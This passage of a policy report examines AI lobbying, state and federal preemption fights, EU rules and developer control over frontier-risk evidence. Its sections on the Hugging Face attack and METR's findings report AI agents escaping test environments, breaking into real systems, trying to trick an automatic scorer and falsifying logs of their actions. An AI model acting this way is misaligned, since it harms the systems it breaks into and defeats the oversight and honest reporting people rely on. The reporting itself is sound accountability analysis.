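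Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had watered down the RAISE Act, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law. Lehane agreed that his team had particular success through the two governors. Their agreement is better evidence than either claim alone, although Lehane, as a lobbyist, wants to show results and Calvin, his opponent, wants to assign blame. Hochul's office did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

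The change can also be defended on its merits. When two states use the same definitions, companies can comply more easily and officials can compare the reports they receive. These benefits explain the shared definitions much better than they explain the smaller fines, since a company can follow one set of rules in both states whatever the penalty for breaking them. They also don't explain why Hochul gave up the ban on releasing dangerous models.

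The companies did not get everything. Hochul's first proposal reportedly would have replaced nearly the whole bill with California's text, but the legislature kept the 72-hour deadline and secured a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Both go further than SB 53. Among the state laws, RAISE is still the one where company pressure best explains the difference between the two texts. Records of Hochul's meetings that autumn would help show how much of the change her office wanted anyway. President Trump's order against state AI laws, issued days before she signed, gave her another reason to be careful.

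### Utah, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois

| Law | Pressure | Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | White House letter against it | Stopped in the state Senate, 2026 | The administration's own aims |
| Colorado AI Act | Lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department | Rewritten, May 2026 | Company and federal pressure, and the governor's doubts |
| Connecticut SB 5 | A trade group asked for a veto | Signed, 2026 | The state's own aims; the industry lost |
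| Illinois SB 315 | OpenAI endorsed it | Passed with mandatory outside audits, 2026 | Agreement between lawmakers, safety groups and a developer |

Utah's HB 286 resembled SB 53, with an added duty to publish child protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Fiefia, its sponsor, withdrew it and plans to bring it back next session. The letter followed naturally from the president's order two months earlier, and there is no public evidence that a company asked for it. But companies had been asking the administration to override state laws for much longer, so they may have influenced the policy even if they had no part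 in the letter.

Colorado's 2024 act regulated AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, rather than frontier risk. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with one based mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The lawsuits surely made a rewrite more attractive, but some rewrite was likely without them, because Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original and the legislature had already postponed it once.

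In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed SB 5 at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May. He signed it. The industry clearly failed to stop the bill, but the sponsors may have softened it beforehand to win Lamont's signature. His opposition had helped stop earlier AI bills in 2024 and 2025.

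Calvin, a critic of OpenAI, had expected the company to ask Illinois for a copy of the California and New York laws without audits, and he called its endorsement of the audits a pleasant surprise. It is not public whether OpenAI obtained other changes before it endorsed the bill. In July Lehane praised Illinois for adding independent verification, but warned other states against "policy creep" beyond the elements the three states shared (Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). He calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another until Congress can adopt the common version. OpenAI therefore treats the Illinois law as a model for other states and hopes it will also limit what they require.

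In September, the company endorsed four more California bills, including some it had earlier declined to support. All four had already passed the legislature, so its endorsement could not have changed their text. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that Newsom signed two of them.

### Federal preemption

Most of the large developers want preemption, a federal override of state AI laws, while Anthropic has opposed it where there is no adequate federal standard. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal to the White House would have put no federal rules in place of the state ones. Its framework was voluntary, with what OpenAI called "a single, efficient 'front door' to the federal government", according to Fortune (2025). The proposals since then have been getting narrower:

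| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Republican budget bill | Freezes them for ten years |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Orders the Justice Department to challenge them in court and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Overrides those on AI development for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bars new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
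| November 2026 | FRONTIER Act, planned rewrite | Overrides only weaker ones ("floor preemption") |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year freeze that some companies had wanted, and a second attempt to block state AI laws failed that autumn. In *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025), the Tech Oversight Project accused "Big Tech CEOs and their Republican allies" of reviving the idea. Trump then issued the executive order, which gave the companies much less than a statute would have, because a president can direct lawsuits and federal grants but cannot repeal a state's law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which some state AI laws would be "impliedly preempted". EPIC replied that the commission lacks this power, and no court has decided the question.

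Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, instead offered binding federal safety duties in return for preemption in their June draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a document from Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Safety groups objected. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake", and his group paid for ads in Trahan's home state. A letter from 203 state lawmakers also opposed it. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that its preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

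Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act with much narrower preemption, a change that Trahan's office said came from feedback. *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes praise for the bill from safety groups and think tanks but not from any AI developer. Some of these groups had interests of their own, since they promote the independent verification that the bill would require. Bullock was now enthusiastic. The opponents of preemption had changed the text despite having far less money than the companies.

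The companies still had reasons to like the July version. It would have stopped states from adding to the federal duties, and it would have made emergency orders by the commerce secretary the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Developers would have had a hearing and the right to go to court, which are important protections after what happened to Anthropic at the Pentagon. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to admit licensed outside assessors at any time and could have been fined $1 million a day. Lehane called the sponsors' work a productive step and said many provisions deserved support.

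OpenAI's June blueprint shows that it cared most about preempting state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors on which the safety rules would depend. A company that wants one national rulebook might reasonably start with who writes the rules, but a state that gave up its law on those terms would not know what it was getting in return. Anthropic published a framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, proposing a testing regime modelled on aviation safety.

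The midterm elections probably explain the November rewrite. On 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build other AI systems. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text, so it is unclear who would decide whether a state law counts as stricter.

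Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, now says that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the industry wants a harmonised national approach (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal floor would not achieve that, because companies could still face stricter rules in some states. Neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, who appeared on the panel with Schruers, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

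Company pressure helps explain why preemption keeps returning after each defeat, but companies are not the only ones who want a single standard. Obernolte and the White House also argue for one on grounds of national competitiveness. It is unclear from the record how much the companies influenced their views.

### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the tech trade group CCIA, argued for preemption by estimating that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the savings estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity.

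About $561 billion of this money, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from businesses adopting AI faster, so "saving" is a misleading word for most of it. The estimate depends on state laws slowing adoption substantially, preemption removing most of that delay, faster adoption raising productivity, and the higher output becoming taxable income. The total falls if any of these effects is weak.

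Federal revenue is usually around 17% of gross domestic product (GDP), so $561 billion in extra revenue implies roughly $3.3 trillion in extra output. Total US output over the decade should be about $370 trillion, so preemption would have to make the economy about 0.9% larger on average over the decade. If the gain built up steadily from zero, it would have to reach about 1.5% by 2035. That is a very large effect for a change in the division of power between Washington and the states, especially since companies have been adopting AI quickly while states have been legislating.

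The estimate also has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act, the bill now before Congress. It covers state AI laws in general, while the bill would override only a few laws about catastrophic risk, which apply to a handful of developers. A bank that uses AI to answer customers' questions doesn't have to publish a frontier safety framework, so removing that requirement can't make the bank adopt AI any sooner. State laws on hiring, consumer protection or children are more likely to affect adoption, and the bill would leave most of these in place. A budget estimate also leaves out any harm that state laws prevent, except where the harm reduces tax revenue.

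CCIA's $600 billion figure has a sound argument behind it, since a small company that sells in 50 states may spend a lot on lawyers. But a useful estimate would start with what particular laws require and whom they cover. I would give the figure no weight in deciding on frontier preemption, and legislators seem to have given it little. The Senate rejected the freeze before CCIA published the figure, and the House bill has since moved further from what the association wants.

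### The EU's code of practice and its delays

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, and makers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it over several drafts, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory, an anti-lobbying group, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters while civil society groups had much less access.

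In the first draft, the risks that every signatory must assess included large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final code dropped both and kept four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A shorter list means less work for developers, and Google and Meta had publicly called the drafts unworkable. The drafters also had a legal reason to shorten it, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination doesn't require an advanced model. That reason is less convincing for automated AI research, which does require one.

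OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to show that it complies with the Act some other way. The code is a compromise in which developers won changes to the details and accepted the main duties, including serious ones on safety testing that no US law then imposed.

The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to its technology laws, mainly delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the omnibus moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so frontier developers gained less from it than companies that build or use high-risk systems.

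In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause, which the European Commission publicly refused. That November it proposed the postponement. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, which was a good reason for some delay, regardless of who asked for it. The Commission had also made competitiveness one of its main goals, and the Trump administration was complaining about EU technology rules. The late standards don't explain the length of the delay, and the Commission has not published the internal advice that might.

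## Who produces and controls the evidence on frontier risk?

Most of the laws that emerged from these fights rely on company disclosures, so officials learn about frontier risk largely from the companies they regulate. If the companies also decide what to look for and report, they can affect policy without lobbying for amendments.

### What only the developers can see

A developer can run models that it has not released and may never release. It knows what data it used for training and which behaviour the training rewarded. Its logs show what customers ask for, including attempts to misuse the model, and it has the results of its own tests, including any it hasn't published. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), which is mostly about social media, compares the position of technology companies to that of oil and gas companies if they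 alone held the data on fossil fuels and the climate, and had legal reasons to keep it private. The comparison is too strong for an AI model that anyone can buy access to, but it fits the training data and the logs.

Outsiders can learn a lot about a released model by using it. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs 17 tests on leading models, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, but it has also developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's open models were among the worst performers on the tracker, so the partnership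 does not seem to have biased the results in its favor.

Tests like these begin when a model goes on sale, which can be too late because a model may do damage while its developer is still testing it. An unreleased research model led the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and no outsider could have examined it beforehand without OpenAI's permission.

### From an internal test to a published finding

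Developers usually report on risk in a system card, a document on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards that comes out with the model. A finding has to get through several decisions before the public can read it:

| Step | Who decides | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | The developer's staff | Risks nobody tested for, and abilities that a hurried test missed |
| System card | The developer | Unfavourable results, the exact test questions, and models that stay inside the company |
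| Outside test | The developer chooses whom to invite and on what terms; the tester chooses methods within them | Anything beyond the agreed scope or time |
| Publication | The developer, and for outside tests usually both sides | Redacted passages, and findings that come too late to matter |

A test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, since testers who work longer or give it better tools often find that it can do more. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025 for a relatively short time, using only simple tools. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores (Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, a repost of a TechCrunch article). A developer's own staff face the same problem under more pressure to release, and they can stop early and truthfully report that they found no dangerous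 ability.

The choice of statistical threshold matters too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare studies by Meta. One, which measured the benefits of its platforms for well-being, accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance. Research with outside academics on possible harms to the 2020 election used a much stricter threshold. It found that leaving Facebook was associated with a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump. This result had a 1.5% probability of arising by chance, which rose to 7.6% after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run, and they reported it as not significant. The correction was good practice. The fault was in applying a looser standard to the study of benefits.

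Developers then choose what goes into the system card. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies usually disclosed tests of their main models' risks but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test material. A model that has already seen the test questions can look more capable than it is. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk but lets them choose the tests.

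A reader can't tell whether a published result is the only one or the best of ten. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Facebook paper that attributed a fall in hate speech to the removal of several accounts, and say they knew of no paper by the company about a measure that had failed. Readers can notice some omissions by comparing documents over time. Free Systems' website *Model Cards*, which turns system cards into trading cards, shows what changes from one model to the next. But this only works if the developer reported the test at least once.

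### How much the companies disclose

The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. Some cover whether a company tests for risks before release, publishes the code for those tests, and names the outsiders who evaluated the model. Others cover water use, marketing channels and staff structure, so a score is only a rough guide to openness about frontier risk.

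The average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last. The frontier developers and Amazon scored as follows:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | |

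The average transparency score fell from 58 to 41 in a year, but the researchers had made the index harder. They introduced 55 new indicators, changed 36 and kept only 9 unchanged. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advised caution about the fall. Some of the fall was real, because a few companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

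Participation is better evidence that companies became less willing to disclose information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to prepare a report on themselves, compared with 30% in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. Anthropic did not submit a report either, so the researchers compiled one from public documents, using an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude and checking everything it found.

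Companies can also raise their scores by taking part. After the researchers sent out their first results, companies supplied corrections and new disclosures that added 9.71 points on average. The index therefore partly measures effort, which is reasonable because a company that tries harder tells the public more.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain nothing from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, scored much better, perhaps because their customers ask more questions. IBM's models are also less capable than the frontier developers', so IBM has fewer secrets that a rival or a criminal would want. A company with a dangerous model probably shouldn't aim for a perfect score. But protecting secrets does not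 explain why no company would publish the overlap between its training and test data.

### The terms on which outsiders get in

Under voluntary agreements with developers, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some models before release. CAISI's predecessor signed the first of these agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Neither body can order a developer to hand over a model, so the developer ultimately decides when testing starts and which version the testers see. Some of what the institutes learn also stays secret for security reasons. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

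The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of existing evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes two problems for policymakers. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves. The report's own evidence is limited by the same gaps. On biological weapons, for instance, some of its most important evidence is that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that a model would help a novice make such weapons.

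METR has had some of the deepest access of any outside group. In May 2026 it published what it calls the first industry-wide assessment of the risk that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) might act against the company using them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it a lot of non-public information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from test environments, making up results or hiding what they had done.

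According to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each of the four participating companies received a private report and could then approve the use of its non-public evidence. METR probably couldn't have seen the evidence without agreeing to this, but readers of the public report can't know what a company held back. xAI did not take part.

### The attack on Hugging Face

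The events of July 2026 show how these arrangements worked under strain. OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to test whether its agents could exploit security flaws on their own. The agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report, Forlini's summary of that report in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

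| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the message board; staff on call decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who did it |
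| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an internal alert, concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical report |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, publish theirs |

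The victim disclosed the attack first. OpenAI then went public a day after it had worked out what happened, and there is no sign that it knew earlier and kept quiet. Its worse failure was noticing the agents' behaviour in May and again in June without understanding how serious it was. State reporting deadlines would not have helped much, because they start when a developer discovers an incident.

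If Hugging Face had said nothing, OpenAI would probably still have discovered the break-in, since it found its agents' traces through an internal alert on 19 July. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have announced the attack, because by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI and many people were looking for the culprit.

Outside investigators changed the story in two ways. Early accounts described one or two agents, but METR found that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. Early accounts also said the agents were stealing the answers to the test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer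 worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers, and they had a large project to falsify the logs of their own actions. This motive is more disturbing than stealing answers for anyone worried about losing control of AI systems.

OpenAI had said that the models meant no harm and were only pursuing the evaluation, a claim that suits a developer. Fortune (2026) reported that the findings of Hugging Face, the victim, supported this. Adrien Carreira, who worked on them, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's agreement counts for more than OpenAI's assurance because Hugging Face had its own logs and no reason to flatter OpenAI.

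### What the investigators could not look into

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate and set the limits of the investigation. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They focused on 7–13 July. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's handling of the affair, according to the statement reposted by beSpacific (2026).

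OpenAI could also redact the investigators' report. The investigators wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR (2026) adds that it changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and that it did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Few companies let outsiders read so much raw material so soon after a disaster, and METR was open about the conditions. But the independent account covers only what the agents did, which leaves the company's own account as the only one of what its staff did.

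In late July METR had said that a proper investigation would need to include running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for signs that training had rewarded the bad behaviour. OpenAI's report did address training. Axios reports that some models had received positive rewards after using unauthorised methods, including one that broke into the program it was supposed to recreate and copied the answer. This is important evidence about the cause, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked it.

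OpenAI's 37-page report left out the prompt that its researchers gave the agents, and OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about it. The report also left out some of the messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. It was almost entirely prose, whereas Hugging Face's report had included code and evidence from its systems.

Attorneys general may obtain more evidence than invited researchers because they can compel a company to hand over documents. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena the week the reports came out, and others asked it to preserve its records. California's November lawsuit could bring out more evidence, as Anthropic's case against the Pentagon did.

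### Other break-ins

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

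The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted the others. Anthropic may have searched its old logs after reading about Hugging Face and found incidents it had missed. Or it may have already known about some of them and decided that disclosure had become easier or silence riskier. Either way, outside attention seems to have brought out evidence that ordinary reporting had not.

The longest delay was in Australia, where AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June and the government learned of it in September. A government can't assess what happened to its citizens' records, or warn them, until it knows about the access. The three-month gap could mean poor monitoring or a decision to wait. These call for different remedies, so it matters when the developer knew.

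### Research that companies pay for

University researchers could fill some of these gaps, but many of them depend on the companies for money, data or computing power. Wei and colleagues call this academic capture. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how it can work without anybody acting dishonestly. A company funds only researchers whose methods or interests already suit it, and those researchers then publish more, win better posts and end up reviewing other people's papers. In medicine, studies funded by drug and device manufacturers regularly report better results for the products than other studies do.

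The article argues from examples rather than measurement. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who received its awards or fellowships, but a search of OpenAlex, a database of academic work, found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. This gap may not reflect widespread failure to disclose, because the first number counts people and the second counts papers, and a doctoral student with a fellowship may publish little or work on something unrelated. The database may also miss some acknowledgements. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found individual cases of non-disclosure, which are better evidence, and attributed them to lax habits.

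Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, tried to measure the influence of company money on the whole field of AI. They collected 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences and used the acknowledgements to see who had funded them. Companies funded 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. They then counted citations:

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index | h5-index as a share of papers |
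|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 4% |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 2% |

An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers had at least 570 citations each. Gnewuch and Ruas's main result, that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited against 4% and 2% of the others, comes from dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers. This favors small groups, because an h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers. Even if all the papers were equally good, the group with five times as many would score lower. Medians are a fairer comparison, and the median industry-funded paper received about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or non-profit funding.

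Some of the paper's other claims are weaker than they look. Gnewuch and Ruas take a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations to mean that funding type explains 13.3% of the variation in citations. The share explained is the square of the correlation, which is under 2%. They also call industry-funded research insular because it cites other industry-funded papers more than average. By the same measure, the other two groups favoured papers from their own group even more.

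High citation counts aren't evidence of bias, since companies publish popular tools, such as Meta's PyTorch, that thousands of researchers have good reason to cite. The data also stop in 2022 and cover all of AI, from computer vision to web search. A more relevant figure, quoted from earlier research, is that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. Even this shows only that companies had an opportunity to influence the papers, not that they did. Medical researchers have compared the conclusions of drug studies that addressed the same question with and without company funding, but nobody seems to have done this for frontier risk.

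Counting a company's conference papers may also understate its influence. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies are moving their work to preprints and their own websites, where it doesn't need a reviewer's approval. Companies have always published system cards this way.

### Findings that never come out

In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left the company after telling colleagues its economic research team was turning into an advocacy arm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had written to staff that the company should build solutions to difficult problems as well as publish research about them. A spokesman replied that OpenAI had hired its first chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research.

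Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can publish more research while becoming choosier about which results it releases. Job losses are not a frontier risk in the sense used here, but OpenAI decides whether to publish its research on both subjects. The report relies largely on former and anonymous staff, and outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI held back a paper for its conclusions or its quality, because they can't read it.

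A company can also avoid producing evidence. Meta employees told the US Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children who used its virtual reality headsets. They also said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Nothing comparable is public about a developer's work on frontier risk. Such avoidance would be hard to detect, because a system card lists the tests a developer ran but seldom those it decided not to run.

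### Evidence against their own interests

Much of the most alarming evidence about frontier models comes from the companies that built them. OpenAI disclosed that it had missed warnings in May and June, that its agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, and that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. Two months before the attack, four developers voluntarily gave METR the material for the 44 incidents it documented. Several companies have said that their models needed extra safeguards against biological misuse before release. Tobacco and asbestos companies hid what they knew for decades, but concealment alone doesn't describe how AI companies have behaved.

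The companies have several reasons to be open. Some laws now require it, employees can talk to reporters, and the victim of a hack may find out anyway. Many of the companies' researchers also worry about these risks. Warnings may help to sell products or win favourable rules, but a company's motive for admitting that its agents broke into a server doesn't change the fact that they did.

A developer's report that its model did something dangerous is better evidence than a report that it found no danger. The developer usually has little to gain by inventing an incident, and the victim may be able to confirm it. When a developer reports no danger, readers have to trust that it looked hard enough and published everything relevant. Officials who give the two kinds of report equal weight will tend to underestimate the risk.

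The incidents that companies admit to are also a poor basis for comparing them. METR's 44 incidents come from the four developers that gave it access. Ranking companies by known incidents would make those four look worse than xAI, which scored 14 on the transparency index, and would penalize them for answering METR's questions.

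## Is the demand for evidence-based AI policy a safeguard or a delay?

Evidence-based AI policy is the position that costly AI rules should wait for, or rest on, strong scientific evidence of risk. One reason people argue about it is that developers hold much of the evidence on frontier risk, so making laws wait for evidence gives developers some control over when a law can pass. Supporters want to keep legislators from passing expensive laws against dangers that may never arrive. Critics think the demand for evidence delays even the rules that would produce it.

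The phrase "evidence-based policy" spread quickly in 2024, during the fight over California's SB 1047. A writer for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noticed "a sudden uptick" in calls for it from academics, executives and politicians. Many of these people doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe and had criticised the bill. They may have wanted a respectable way to stop the bill, but people who doubt a risk also have an honest reason to ask for evidence of it.

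### The case for a high standard of proof

Seventeen researchers published the best-known version of the argument, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), on 24 September 2024, five days before the veto. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They warned that a major law could do more harm than good if legislators did not clearly understand the risks. They also noted that the EU's AI Act and a US executive order singled out models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and that nobody had solid evidence for where those thresholds were set.

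The researchers wanted studies of marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines. If a model explains how to make a poison, but a student could find the same instructions online in ten minutes, a rule aimed at the model would impose a burden without protecting anyone. If the model also corrects the student's mistakes at each step, which a search engine can't do, the marginal risk may be large. The comparison keeps legislators from blaming AI for dangers that existed before it.

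Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton, go further in their book *AI Snake Oil*. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes them as writing that it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence, AI that equals people at almost all mental tasks. An insurer can price the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down. There is no such record of disasters caused by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should not act on speculative estimates of their probability.

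Newsom took a milder position. In the veto message published by the California Governor's Office, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He was asking for a well-founded forecast of how AI capabilities will develop. Scott Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that some of the leading minds in AI had helped write the bill and that calling it unscientific was absurd.

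Others applied different standards of evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood AI's marginal risks. A forecast might take months and a measurement of marginal risk might take years, while a mass-casualty attack is what the bill's supporters hoped to prevent. People call all of these demands "evidence-based", so legislators can learn little from the label about how long they would have to wait.

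How much evidence a rule needs should also depend on what the rule costs. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage. A $1 billion rule is worth having if it makes the catastrophe one percentage point less likely, while a $10 million rule needs to reduce the probability by only a hundredth of a point. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody can tell these two reductions apart, which is a good objection to the expensive rule. But the same ignorance should make people less sure that the risk is too small to justify the cheap one. The restriction to "highly committal" policy therefore matters, and people who cite the seventeen researchers against every AI rule have left it out.

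### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues, who do not object to evidence itself, argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a policymaker who insists on a lot of it will neglect certain risks. One source of bias is that companies disclose selectively. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an early AI assistant, threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers could not learn from it.

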